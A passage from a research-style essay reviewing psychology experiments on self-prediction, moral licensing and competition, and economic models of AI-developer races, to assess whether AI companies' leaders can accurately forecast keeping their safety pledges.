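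People may see pressure acting on others but not on themselves partly because they judge themselves by their own moral intentions. In line with this, people who were more inclined to suspect their own motives showed a smaller difference between how they judged themselves and others. The same habit could easily distort forecasts, because someone who remembers a past lapse as well-meant has little reason to think it predicts what she will do next time.

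Some of this feeling of superiority could be reasonable. People know less about the average person than about themselves, so it makes sense to rate the average person cautiously, near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to separate the reasonable part from the rest. They analyzed responses from 270 people recruited online, who rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits from 1 to 7, and also rated how desirable each trait was. Participants typically gave themselves about 5.9 for honesty and the average person about 4.4.

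For moral traits, participants' ratings of themselves rose by an average of 0.76 points for each extra point of desirability, while their ratings of the average person rose by only 0.21 points. The researchers then calculated how much of this 0.55-point gap was justified. Almost all participants described themselves as highly moral, so each participant's self-description was a good guide to how others described themselves, with a similarity of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Given that similarity, a participant who rated the average person at 0.21 should have rated herself at 0.21 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.25. Only about 0.04 points of the gap were therefore justified.

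By this measure, 90% of participants inflated their moral qualities. For traits related to competence, such as being hard-working, 81% did, and for traits such as warmth, 50% did, which is what we would expect if people overrated and underrated themselves equally often.

The calculation compares people's ratings with how others describe themselves, not with how anyone behaves. It shows that people apply a double standard, but not whether they think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. In the terms used for developers, it is evidence of overplacement, not overestimation. Tappin and McKay also point out that underrating other people's morals may be sensible, because trusting a cheat can do more harm than distrusting an honest person. A developer may have a similar reason to be suspicious of its rivals' pledges, although this gives it no reason to trust its own.

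### Whether the blind spot is really about oneself

The jigsaw experiment compared a self-forecast about one person with a peer forecast about a percentage of people. Critcher and Dunning found that this difference affects the answers even when neither question is about oneself. Their academic honesty experiment, which found a 14-point gap between answers about one random student and answers about students in general, was a pilot for six further studies.

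In one of these, 307 Cornell students forecast ten kinds of behaviour over the next 30 days. For five selfless acts, such as giving up a bus seat to an elderly person, they gave a randomly chosen student a 36% chance of doing each one, on average, but thought that only 28% of all students would. For five selfish acts, such as copying answers in an exam, the two forecasts did not reliably differ.

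Critcher and Dunning think that people predict an individual's behavior by considering that person's conscience, but predict a crowd's behavior by considering social pressure. They tested this with a game in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to give another player, with a minimum of one cent. They told some forecasters that the players would know each other's identities, and others that the players would never meet. Anonymity made the forecasters expect more players to give only a cent, but it didn't change what they expected of one particular stranger, "Participant 66,864".

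So people ignored the situation even when predicting the behaviour of somebody they knew only by a number. This experiment had just 90 participants, but if the result is right, some of people's apparent failure to see how situations affect themselves is a failure to see how situations affect any individual. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing the question typically moved forecasts of selfless acts by 8 to 14 points, whereas students in the jigsaw experiment thought they were about 40 points more likely than their peers to help in a group.

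The finding also raises doubts about how well developers can predict each other. People asked whether one named company will keep its pledge might think about that company's values and forget the pressure on it. Asking them what share of companies in the same position would keep such a pledge should make the pressure come to mind more easily.

### Whether people who feel superior behave better

Some people do behave better than their peers, and they may be right to think so. Helion, Ulichney and colleagues (2023), in *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, surveyed 1,023 people at an American university in the first weeks of the Covid-19 lockdown. On a scale from 0 to 6, respondents rated their own limits on social contact at about 5.2 and their average peer's at about 3.4. They can't all have been that far ahead, because they were one another's peers. But those who thought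 they were further ahead generally reported more restrictions than their peers reported, with a correlation of 0.55.

That correlation is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Nobody observed what the respondents did, so Helion and colleagues could only compare one set of claims with another. Both measures in the correlation also started from the person's own rating. One subtracted the person's guess about their peers, and the other subtracted the average of what the peers reported. The shared rating would produce a positive correlation even if everyone guessed about their peers at random.

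Games with real money are a better test, because researchers can see what people do. Tappin and McKay used two such games in *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, with more than 800 people in each study. In one, a player could send up to 20 cents to a partner. The researchers tripled the amount, and the partner decided how much to send back. In the other, a player decided how much of 30 cents to share. How morally superior people felt did not predict how much they sent, returned or shared.

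People who thought well of their own morals gave slightly more, as did people who thought well of other people's morals. Feeling superior combines a high opinion of oneself with a low opinion of others, so the two tendencies may have cancelled each other out. People's views of the average person mattered more to how superior they felt, accounting for about 64% of the variation. All the links with giving were weak, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.15.

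If companies are similar, outsiders can learn almost nothing about how a developer will behave from its belief that it is more responsible than its rivals. The belief may mostly reflect a low opinion of the rivals. Tappin and McKay expect their results to hold for larger sums, because earlier reviews found that larger stakes change behaviour in these games only slightly. But a decision worth billions of dollars is very different from any laboratory game.

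### Differences between cultures

People in some countries seem to make these errors less. In several studies, including the Mallorca experiment with sweets, Dunning and his colleagues found that people from collectivist cultures predicted their own behavior more accurately. Dunning suggests that Western Europeans and North Americans learn to see their actions as products of their own will, while people in countries such as Japan pay more attention to social roles and obligations. Tappin and McKay similarly note that East Asians report feeling less superior than Westerners do.

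The bias may also take a different form in other cultures instead of disappearing. Helion and colleagues cite research in which Americans exaggerated their independence while people in Japan exaggerated how much they cared about the group, so people may exaggerate whatever their society admires. They also cite a finding that Americans judged their own breaches of Covid-19 rules as more acceptable than other people's, while people in China did not. But in one of the replications by Chandrashekar and colleagues, students in Hong Kong rated their own lives as less predictable than other people's, just as Americans had, though the sample was only 47 students.

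This research does not justify concluding that Chinese developers know themselves better than American ones, especially since both are in a race where either independence or loyalty to the company could be a reason to release a model early.

### What each explanation would predict for a developer

Nobody has run these experiments on the leaders of an AI developer, so applying the results to them is an inference. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and a company could test some of those predictions privately.

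If leaders overlook how their own situation affects them, they will say their company is equally likely to keep a safety pledge whether or not a rival is about to release a better model, but they will expect their rivals' resolve to depend on the competition. A board could test this by asking leaders how likely their company and its rivals are to keep such a pledge, with and without that pressure. Giving the same forecast for their own company in both cases wouldn't prove a bias, since the company might have arrangements that protect the decision from competition, but its leaders should then be able to describe them.

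If leaders trust their intentions too much, their confidence will rise more than their reliability after a frightening incident, when their resolve is strongest. They will also see little value in measures that would help them keep their word, such as regular progress reports to someone outside the company. They might refuse these reports for other reasons, such as cost or secrecy, so it would be more revealing if they refused them but recommended them for their competitors.

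Leaders who put hopes ahead of past records will describe next year's safety plans when asked about their own reliability, but judge their rivals by what they did last year. Leaders who judge themselves by their motives will call a weakening of their own framework an honest correction and a similar change by a rival a retreat. They may also present a pledge as a matter of character, then blame circumstances when they break it. Balcetis and Dunning found a similar switch in how people think about charity. People treated giving as a question of character until they had the chance to donate, and then explained their own decisions by the situation.

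The prediction about intentions has the best experimental support, because Koehler and Poon changed people's intentions and circumstances separately. People's forecasts of their own behaviour depended mostly on their intentions, while what they actually did depended mostly on their circumstances. This implies that developers whose leaders care deeply about safety would probably behave better than those whose leaders don't, but may also overestimate how well they will behave by more.

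## Whether good deeds make later misconduct more likely

Some psychologists think a good deed can make people behave worse afterwards because they feel they have earned some leeway, an effect called moral licensing. Somebody who gives blood in the morning, for example, might feel freer to pad her expenses in the afternoon. The rival idea, moral consistency, is that one good deed makes the next more likely because people want to live up to what they have already done. A developer that has delayed a model or paid for expensive safety research can cite that record as a reason to trust it. If licensing is the stronger tendency, though, the developer would be less careful just after doing these things.

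### The hiring experiment

Research on licensing largely began with *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In one of its experiments, 132 Princeton students made two imaginary hiring decisions. They first chose among five applicants to a consulting firm, one of whom had the best grades and a relevant degree from a prestigious college. For about half the students, this star applicant was a white woman or a black man. The other students saw the same record with a white man's photograph. The remaining four applicants were always white men. Most students (83%) chose the star, but only those in the first group could show by doing so that they weren't prejudiced.

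The students then said whether a second job was better suited to one sex or one ethnicity. Some imagined running a cement company that needed someone to negotiate with building contractors, and others imagined leading a police force whose officers told racist jokes. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured a man or a white officer, students who had been able to pick a woman or a black man averaged 4.8 and the others averaged 4.4. Picking the best applicant had required no sacrifice from the first group and was weak evidence of their attitudes, but it seems to have made them more comfortable expressing a preference that could look prejudiced.

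The good deed may have let the students express a dubious preference and still feel like decent people. Or it may have made them less worried about what the experimenter would think. The difference matters to a developer because safety work that nobody hears about could license later carelessness only if the effect comes from self-image.

Monin and Miller tried to separate these explanations in an experiment with 30 students. Some of them received the second task from a new experimenter who, they believed, would never see their first answers. If the licence depended on reputation, it should have disappeared for these students, but they averaged 4.8, almost the same as students who had one experimenter throughout (4.9) and more than students who had no chance to pick a black applicant (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that self-image was at least part of the explanation. But with about ten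 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a large effect of reputation.

### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of d = 0.31. With an effect of that size, if we compared a random person who had just done a good deed with one who hadn't, the first would behave worse about 59% of the time.

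The average study had only 81 participants, however, which gave it less than a 30% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80% chance would have required about 330. When studies this small keep detecting an effect, many that failed to detect one probably went unpublished. Blanken and her colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

She and other colleagues had already struggled to replicate a well-known result from 2009. In the original experiments, people who wrote a story about themselves using flattering words, such as "generous", then gave less to charity than people who used neutral words. In another version, participants imagined managing a factory in an industry that had agreed to run costly pollution filters 60% of the time. Those who had written about their good qualities said they would run the filters less. This is one of the licensing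 experiments closest to a developer deciding whether to honour a pledge its rivals have also made, but it had at most 17 people in each group.

*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports that Blanken and her colleagues repeated these experiments with 105 Dutch students, 150 Dutch students and then 940 Americans online, and found no licensing in any of the three. Combining their results with the original ones gave an estimated effect of d = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.20 to 0.35. About half the participants didn't write about themselves as instructed, which might have weakened the effect, but those who did showed no licensing either.

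### How researchers correct for missing studies

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to estimate what the average effect would be if every study had been published. They started from a newer collection of studies and fixed several coding errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that was listed as more than 3. This left 76 results with an average of d = 0.27. Two corrections for publication bias then produced very different estimates.

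One correction, PET-PEESE, is based on study size. Small studies produce more erratic results, so if journals mostly publish successes, the small published studies will tend to show larger effects than the big ones. PET-PEESE draws a line through the results from the least precise studies to the most precise, then extends it to an imaginary study so large that chance plays no part. On Kuper and Bott's line, the expected effect is roughly 0.25 for a study with 80 participants, roughly 0.04 for one with 1,000, and -0.05, which is practically zero, for the imaginary study.

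The other correction, a selection model, estimates how much less likely studies were to be published if their results weren't statistically significant. In effect, it then gives extra weight to the nonsignificant results that were published, to account for those that weren't. This gave an estimate of d = 0.18.

The corrections give different results because they rest on different assumptions about how studies go missing. PET-PEESE attributes the whole link between small studies and large effects to missing studies, so it would correct too much if researchers had used small samples only where they rightly expected a large effect. Kuper and Bott doubt that researchers did this, because repeating the same experiments with more people produced smaller effects.

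The selection model assumes a sharp cutoff at statistical significance, but licensing researchers sometimes counted results that just missed it as support. When Kuper and Bott moved the cutoff to allow for this, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. They hadn't planned that analysis, so it is only suggestive. Effects between 0.06 and 0.16 are compatible with both corrections. A multi-laboratory replication with 3,134 participants found an effect of 0.15, so there may well be a small licensing effect.

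Newer replications give the effect less support. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's hiring experiment online with 932 Americans. They found practically no effect when the second job involved ethnicity. When it involved sex, the effect was reversed, and participants who had been able to pick a woman were less inclined to say that the second job suited a man (d between -0.38 and -0.50). In a comment published with Chambers's (2024) *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, a reviewer suggested that students twenty years ago may have felt they were choosing the star candidate despite her sex or his race, whereas people now may feel they are choosing the candidate because of it. This could explain the different results, because the experiment would no longer create the same situation.

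Researchers who choose which experiments to repeat might pick the weakest ones. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, avoided this by drawing studies at random from those that could be run online. They published their plans in advance and used two and a half times as many participants as the originals. They tested 25 findings:

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
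| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. Five findings supported consistency, but most of the replications found neither pattern. If a good deed changes what people do next, in either direction, the change is probably small.

### When licensing and consistency appear

An average near zero could hide licensing in some situations and consistency in others. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, looked for such situations in 217 results from 31,242 participants. Earlier meta-analyses were more likely to find licensing because they left out experiments in which the researchers didn't expect it. Ferguson and colleagues included studies regardless of what the researchers expected.

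They found reliable licensing only when the later behaviour was something bad, such as cheating. The effect was g = 0.25 (g is d adjusted for small samples). When researchers measured good behaviour, such as giving to charity, an earlier good deed didn't reliably reduce it. If the same is true of developers, a good record would be more likely to lead them to break a rule than to spend less on safety research. But the estimate may be too high, because it comes largely from the literature that replicated so badly.

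Consistency was reliable only in "foot-in-the-door" experiments, where people agree to a small request and then face a larger one. In one of these, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The effect was larger, at g = 0.44. This is mildly encouraging for governments that start with modest voluntary commitments and hope to ask for more, although companies advised by lawyers may be harder to influence this way than students.

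The most promising explanation for the mixed results is that moral licensing depends on whether anybody is watching. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined 115 experiments with a total of 21,770 participants and compared those in which participants were observed with those in which they weren't. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was g = 0.51 when participants were observed and -0.01 when they weren't. This suggests that licensing depends on reputation. Once people have shown an observer that they are good, they can behave slightly worse and still be well regarded.

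Reputation would also explain why so many online replications failed, including those by Donnelly and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. It doesn't so easily explain the two failed replications in Dutch laboratories, although those students answered on paper at separate desks. Monin and Miller's result is also hard to explain by reputation, because their 30 students showed just as much licensing in front of a new experimenter who didn't know about their good deed.

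The figure for observed participants is also very uncertain. It comes from only 11 results with 546 participants, and its interval runs from 0 to 0.79. Observation was not randomly assigned, so the observed and unobserved experiments may differ in other ways that affect licensing. A large experiment that randomly varied whether participants were observed would provide much stronger evidence.

### From people to companies

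Licensing is a theory about how one person thinks, but a company's good deeds and its misconduct may come from different departments. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* (Bouzzine and Lueg, 2022) suggests how licensing could spread. (CSR is corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary good works such as charitable giving.) A leader who feels entitled to a lapse may pressure employees to take part in it, and outsiders may excuse the lapse because the company has a good name. The paper's examples are Enron, whose chief executive was a leading philanthropist before its accounting fraud came to light, and Volkswagen, which advertised its efforts to make its cars greener before regulators caught it cheating on emissions tests. These examples are weak evidence because case studies of scandals leave out generous companies that never had one.

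A better test would follow companies over time, as Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong did in a 2013 study of 49 Fortune 500 companies, using data from 1996 to 2002. Nealon, writing for Wong's university, reports that companies that had done more good deeds later did more harm to employees, communities or other stakeholders, at a rate of roughly one harmful action for every five good ones. The pattern was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

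This fits licensing, but also several other explanations. Ormiston and Wong included only companies whose chief executives had received substantial press coverage, and journalists may be particularly interested in companies that do both conspicuous good and harm. Large companies also do more of both. Ormiston and Wong controlled for size, but a company in a hazardous industry might still cause more accidents and spend more on good works to make up for them.

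Good works that come before misconduct don't necessarily cause it either, because a company may do them when it expects trouble. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found similar behavior in individuals. Participants who expected to turn down a black job candidate first tried harder to show that they weren't racist. Velte (2026), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Corporate Misconduct*, reviews 54 studies that use company records, but more studies with the same design wouldn't show whether the good works caused the misconduct.

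An experiment can test whether good deeds cause later misconduct, because the researchers decide who does the good deed. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about donations to charity. Introducing the donations led 24% more workers to shirk their duties. Bouzzine and Lueg add that the effect was particularly strong when the donation was in the worker's own name, as licensing would predict.

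In another experiment, List and Momeni cut workers' wages and put the money into good works. According to Chicago Booth, cheating rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of the wage and by 53% when they redirected 29%. Some of those workers may have cheated because they resented the pay cut. But in a similar setting, other researchers found that workers misreported much less when their employer supported social causes. All these experiments also measured whether employees cheat their employer, which is very different from whether a company endangers the public.

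### What licensing would mean for an AI developer

None of these experiments involved AI developers. But developers publish their safety frameworks and announce their delays, so they are more like the participants who were observed, for whom the estimated effect is largest. If good deeds make later lapses easier by improving reputation, a developer with a good reputation should find it easier to weaken a pledge openly, because it can expect a lenient reaction.

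If good deeds license misconduct by improving a reputation, that wouldn't explain carelessness that outsiders can't see, such as a rushed internal test, because a company doesn't need a good reputation to get away with something nobody will discover. Even in their public conduct, developers are only loosely comparable to the observed participants, who had just made a good impression on a stranger they would probably never see again. Developers face journalists, rivals and regulators who keep records and may judge a lapse more harshly when it follows a string of promises.

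Consistency could also be the stronger influence on developers. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2015), a review of the research, concludes that people are more likely to stay consistent when they think about how a good deed reflects their values, and more likely to treat the deed as license to behave worse when they think concretely about what they did. Donnelly and colleagues list related findings in which costly good deeds led to consistency and free ones to licensing. If this applies to developers, a delay that loses customers should make them more careful, while signing a vague statement of principles might make them less so. But these distinctions rest on individual experiments in a field where most findings haven't replicated, so they are only rough guides.

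OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 shows how hard it would be to test moral licensing on real developers. If OpenAI were unusually careful with its next model, it might be acting consistently with the pause, or still reacting to the security incident that came shortly before it. If OpenAI were less careful, the reason might be a rival's progress rather than licensing. A researcher would need many such episodes and a way to estimate what each company would have done without its good deed.

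Even if licensing worsens developers' conduct, it does not by itself make them overestimate how well they will behave. Suppose a developer normally has an 80% chance of testing a new model fully, but public praise for an earlier delay lowers this to 70%. If its leaders predict 70%, their forecast is accurate. If they still predict 80%, they overestimate themselves by 10 percentage points. If they take the delay as proof of their good character and raise their forecast to 90%, they overestimate themselves by 20. Merritt's participants seem to have had some sense of how useful a good record can be, so leaders might partly foresee the effect, though they might not admit it to themselves.

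This evidence doesn't justify distrusting a developer for having behaved well. Licensing experiments compare people who have just done a good deed with similar people who haven't had the chance, so they don't show how careful people differ from careless ones. A developer that has repeatedly given up money for safety is probably still more likely to do so again than one that never has, and an effect as small as most of the corrected estimates would barely change that.

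## What competition does to conduct in models and experiments

A developer can misjudge how it will act under competitive pressure only if the pressure changes how it acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer can lose market share by delaying a model. This gives developers an incentive to cut corners, but it doesn't show that they do. Economists have modeled the race between developers to work out how strong the incentive is, and experimenters have tested how people respond to it.

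### Why more firms make a race riskier

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race among firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of winning but leaves less for safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely if it wins. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

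A much simpler race, with made-up numbers, shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose all firms have equal budgets, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of everything the firms spend on speed. If the winner put 40% of its budget into speed, its AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each firm wants the best possible chance of winning safely. For a firm that spends a share s of its budget on speed, against n − 1 rivals that each spend a share t, that chance is

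s / (s + (n − 1)t) × (1 − s)

The fraction is the chance of winning, and 1 − s is the chance that the winner's AI is safe. If every firm makes its best choice given what the others do, each spends a share s = (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed. That share is 33% with two firms, 40% with three, and 44% with five. The chance of catastrophe is also s, so it rises from 33% with two firms to 44% with five.

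This happens because extra speed raises a firm's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has more rivals. If a firm in a two-firm race spends a tenth more on speed than its rival, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. In a five-firm race, spending a tenth more than each rival raises its chance from 20% to 21.6%, a relative gain of about 8%. The extra danger is the same in both races, so the firm with four rivals gains proportionally more by accepting it. In the full model, too, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter, according to UChicago Harris (2026).

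### When a promise to go slower pays

Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to a slower, safer approach, because its rivals should then slow down too. The two-firm version of the simple race shows when this works:

| What the first firm does | Speed spending (first firm, rival) | First firm wins safely | Rival wins safely | Catastrophe |
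|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no commitment | 33%, 33% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Commits to 28%, and the rival believes it | 28%, 32% | 33.7% | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Commits to 28%, but the rival doesn't believe it | 28%, 33% | 32.9% | 36.2% | 30.9% |
| Commits to 20%, and the rival believes it | 20%, 29% | 32.7% | 42.0% | 25.3% |

A modest commitment by one firm helps both firms if the rival believes it, although the rival gains more. If the rival doesn't believe it, or if the commitment goes too far, the firm that made it is worse off than if it had promised nothing.

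Even a successful commitment is hard to keep, because once the rival has slowed to 32%, the first firm would do best to go back up to about 33%. The firm therefore needs something that holds it to its promise, but leaders who trust their own intentions may see little need for that.

### Racing towards a bad bet

A firm may even race when it would prefer that nobody built AGI. Suppose that winning safely is worth $100 billion to a firm, a catastrophe would cost it $150 billion whoever caused it, and any winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 150) = −$25 billion. If a rival wins, the firm faces the same chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, so its expected value is −$75 billion. The firm is therefore $50 billion better off winning than losing if somebody is going to win.

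Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms end up in this position once their number passes a critical size. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it can make the race safer when the number of firms is below that size and more dangerous when it is above.

In the example, the $50 billion advantage stays the same however costly the catastrophe is, because the firm pays that cost whether it wins or loses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) generalizes this argument and concludes that even an enormous catastrophe wouldn't deter anyone from racing. That conclusion is too strong if a firm's own choices affect how likely the catastrophe is. A firm may then protect itself by slowing down, and a bigger catastrophe gives it more reason to slow down.

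### How much depends on the assumptions

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that being first is enormously valuable and that resources spent on speed can't also improve safety. Both assumptions could be partly wrong, because the winner gains less if customers can easily switch to a later model, and some safety research may also make a model more useful. They also assume a fixed pool of industry resources when they find that more firms raise the risk, although a new developer may bring its own investors and computers.

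*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead gives each developer its own computing power. Adding developers still makes each one hurry more, as long as the total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each newcomer adds its own danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

Gan is less optimistic about what a single developer can achieve by slowing down. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down a little, its rivals speed up unless the prize for leading the market is large enough compared with what each developer would keep anyway. The prize has to be more than three times as large with three developers, and more than fifteen times as large with five, for the rivals to slow down too. A rule that binds everyone works much better. In Gan's main scenario, three racing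 developers have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 6% under a common speed limit chosen in their joint interest. The scenario assumes the 75%, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they show how much the incentive to race can matter.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger starts when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because each firm does better by holding back even if the other would race. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes restraint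 harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

The middle case is the worrying one for developers that underestimate their rivals' restraint. Two firms that would both have held back may race because each expects the other to. A developer in this position has to predict its rival's conduct to predict its own, so if it misjudges its rival, it will also misjudge how it will act itself.

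In all these models, however, firms know what they will do and why. The models explain why a developer would want to cut corners under pressure, but not why its leaders would fail to predict this. They also describe what a calculating firm would do, and real people may behave better or worse.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Experiments on whether competition makes people behave worse had given conflicting results, partly because researchers tested it in different ways. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited research teams to design their own online experiments. They received 95 designs, chose 50 at random and ran the 45 that the teams delivered in working order. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to one of these designs, and to its version with or without competition.

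The designs varied a lot, including in whether lying or selfishness helped participants win. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning 10p per correct answer. In the competitive version, they earned another 70p if they reported a higher score than somebody else, so lying paid better. In another experiment, participants did a dull computer task and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. In its competitive version, whoever did best at the task out of 25 people won £10, but giving less to charity didn't help anyone win.

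On average, competition made people behave slightly worse (d = -0.09, 95% CI -0.14 to -0.03). A randomly chosen person who had competed would behave worse than one who hadn't about 52% of the time. Because Huber and colleagues included every experiment they ran, unpublished failures can't have distorted this average as they probably did in the research on moral licensing.

The results differed between designs by much more than chance would explain. Seven designs showed worse behaviour under competition, two showed better, and 36 showed no clear difference. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the size of the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would make people behave worse in about 70% of such designs and better in the rest. A very large experiment using one randomly chosen design could plausibly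 find an effect anywhere from -0.42 to 0.25.

A race between AI developers is more like the puzzle task than the charity task, because cutting corners helps a developer win. Bad behaviour also improved a participant's chances in 26 of the 45 designs. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in effect between these designs and the rest, and all the features they examined, taken together, explained only 3 to 6% of the variation. But with so few designs of each type, they could easily have missed a real difference.

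### Losing and falling behind

One of the 45 teams noticed that losing might matter more than competing. Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?*, written by a member of that team, describes an experiment in which two people competed at guessing numbers, then each played a game alone that they could cheat at. Losers cheated more than people who hadn't competed (d = -0.34), while winners were as honest as usual. At that effect size, a random loser would cheat more than a random non-competitor about 60% of the time.

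The team hadn't planned this comparison, and nobody had replicated it when the article appeared. It probably involved only about 100 losers, since each design had around 400 participants. The losers also cheated after the contest was over, when it couldn't help them catch up, so they may have felt resentful or owed something. A developer that falls behind has a more practical reason to cut corners, since doing so could help it catch up.

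Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested something closer to that. They analysed the choices of 338 people who had played a company in a two-company technology race. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step forward, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won a prize, but a winner who had developed unsafely risked a setback that wiped out their earnings from the task. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had developed unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

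The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players seemed to respond more to each other. When the two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, that player's odds of switching to unsafe development were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, although the evidence for this was weaker.

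These patterns also came from unplanned analyses, and they don't prove that a rival's choice caused the player's next one. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without competition. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an unsafe AI model could hurt people who had no say in its release. Still, both experiments suggest that a developer's conduct may depend on its position in the race. If so, a company that makes a pledge while leading has little experience of the conditions that would most tempt it to break that pledge.

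### Why a small average settles so little

The average effect Huber and colleagues found is poor evidence that competition hardly affects AI developers. Their participants competed against anonymous strangers for no more than about 15 minutes, for bonuses that averaged at most £1.70, whereas a developer's employees may have spent years trying to win. As with the students at Cornell, the experiments can't show whether stakes of billions of dollars would make conduct worse or the scrutiny that comes with them would make it better.

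A small effect on each company can also add up across an industry. Suppose that without competition, each of five developers has a 10% chance of skipping an important safety test. The average effect across the 45 designs would raise that to about 12%. If the developers decide independently, the chance that at least one of them skips the test rises from 41% to 46%. With an effect of 0.42, at the harmful end of the range for a single design, each developer's chance would be about 19%, and the chance of at least one skipped test would be 66%. One skipped test may lead to others if rivals copy each other's risks, as the players in the technology race seemed to.

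The same experiments are also weak evidence that competition corrupts people. The average effect was tiny, and there was no clear effect in the half of the designs that the teams rated most informative. Anyone who expects a developer to break its promises because it has rivals needs evidence about that developer's situation, such as how far behind it is and what it would lose by waiting.

### Forecasting one's own conduct under competition

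In the prisoner's dilemma experiment that Dunning describes, people overrated their conduct when a rival could take advantage of them. But the experiment didn't compare a competitive situation with a less competitive one, so it can't show whether people foresee how competition will affect their conduct.

*From self-prediction to self-defeat* (2003), by Kristina Diekmann, Ann Tenbrunsel and Adam Galinsky, reports four studies of negotiation. In the first, people predicted that they would be more competitive against a very competitive opponent than against a less competitive one. In the next two, other people negotiated, and those who expected a very competitive opponent became less competitive. They were prepared to settle for less, made weaker counteroffers and ended up with worse deals. The fourth study compared forecasts and behaviour in the same group of people and again found systematic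 errors in the forecasts.

These negotiators got the direction of pressure's effect wrong, expecting to fight back when they would in fact give in. But failing to bargain hard isn't unethical, and the pressure came from the person they were negotiating with, not from a rival in a race. The studies are therefore most relevant to an employee who expects to stand up to an executive or investor demanding an early release.

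Later research by Diekmann and others suggests that people can partly correct this error. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Techniques*, people predicted their behaviour more accurately after thinking about what would motivate them during the negotiation. When they considered their fear of ending up with no deal, for example, they admitted that they might not fight a competitive opponent. This worked better than listing obstacles did in Poon and colleagues' research, perhaps because thinking about their fears requires people to imagine wanting something different from what they want now.

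Researchers could use Fernández Domingos and Han's race to test more directly whether people foresee how competition affects their own safety choices. They could ask one group how often they would choose unsafe development when ahead, when behind and with no rival, and then have a similar group play under each condition. If the first group expected their choices to stay the same but the second group took more risks after falling behind, the first group would be making the same mistake as the students with the spilled jigsaw puzzle, in a situation much closer to that of an AI developer.

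## How professionals and firms rate themselves against their rivals

Doctors, bankers and scientists have careers that depend on their conduct, unlike most participants in the experiments, and many face commercial pressure every week. In surveys they too tend to say pressure affects other people more than themselves. But a survey can produce that result even if nobody is biased, so the exact wording of the question matters, as do any records of what the respondents did.

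### Doctors and drug companies' gifts

Drug companies give doctors pens, free lunches, travel and speaking fees. Direct payments to US physicians come to more than $2 billion a year, according to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*.

In *Of principles and pens*, Steinman and colleagues (2001) surveyed the 117 residents (doctors in training) in one university's internal medicine programme, and 105 replied. While 61% said that contact with the drug industry did not influence their own prescribing, only 16% believed that other physicians were similarly unaffected. All 13 residents who thought it inappropriate to accept conference lunches had accepted them, and all 18 who thought it inappropriate to accept pens had accepted pens.

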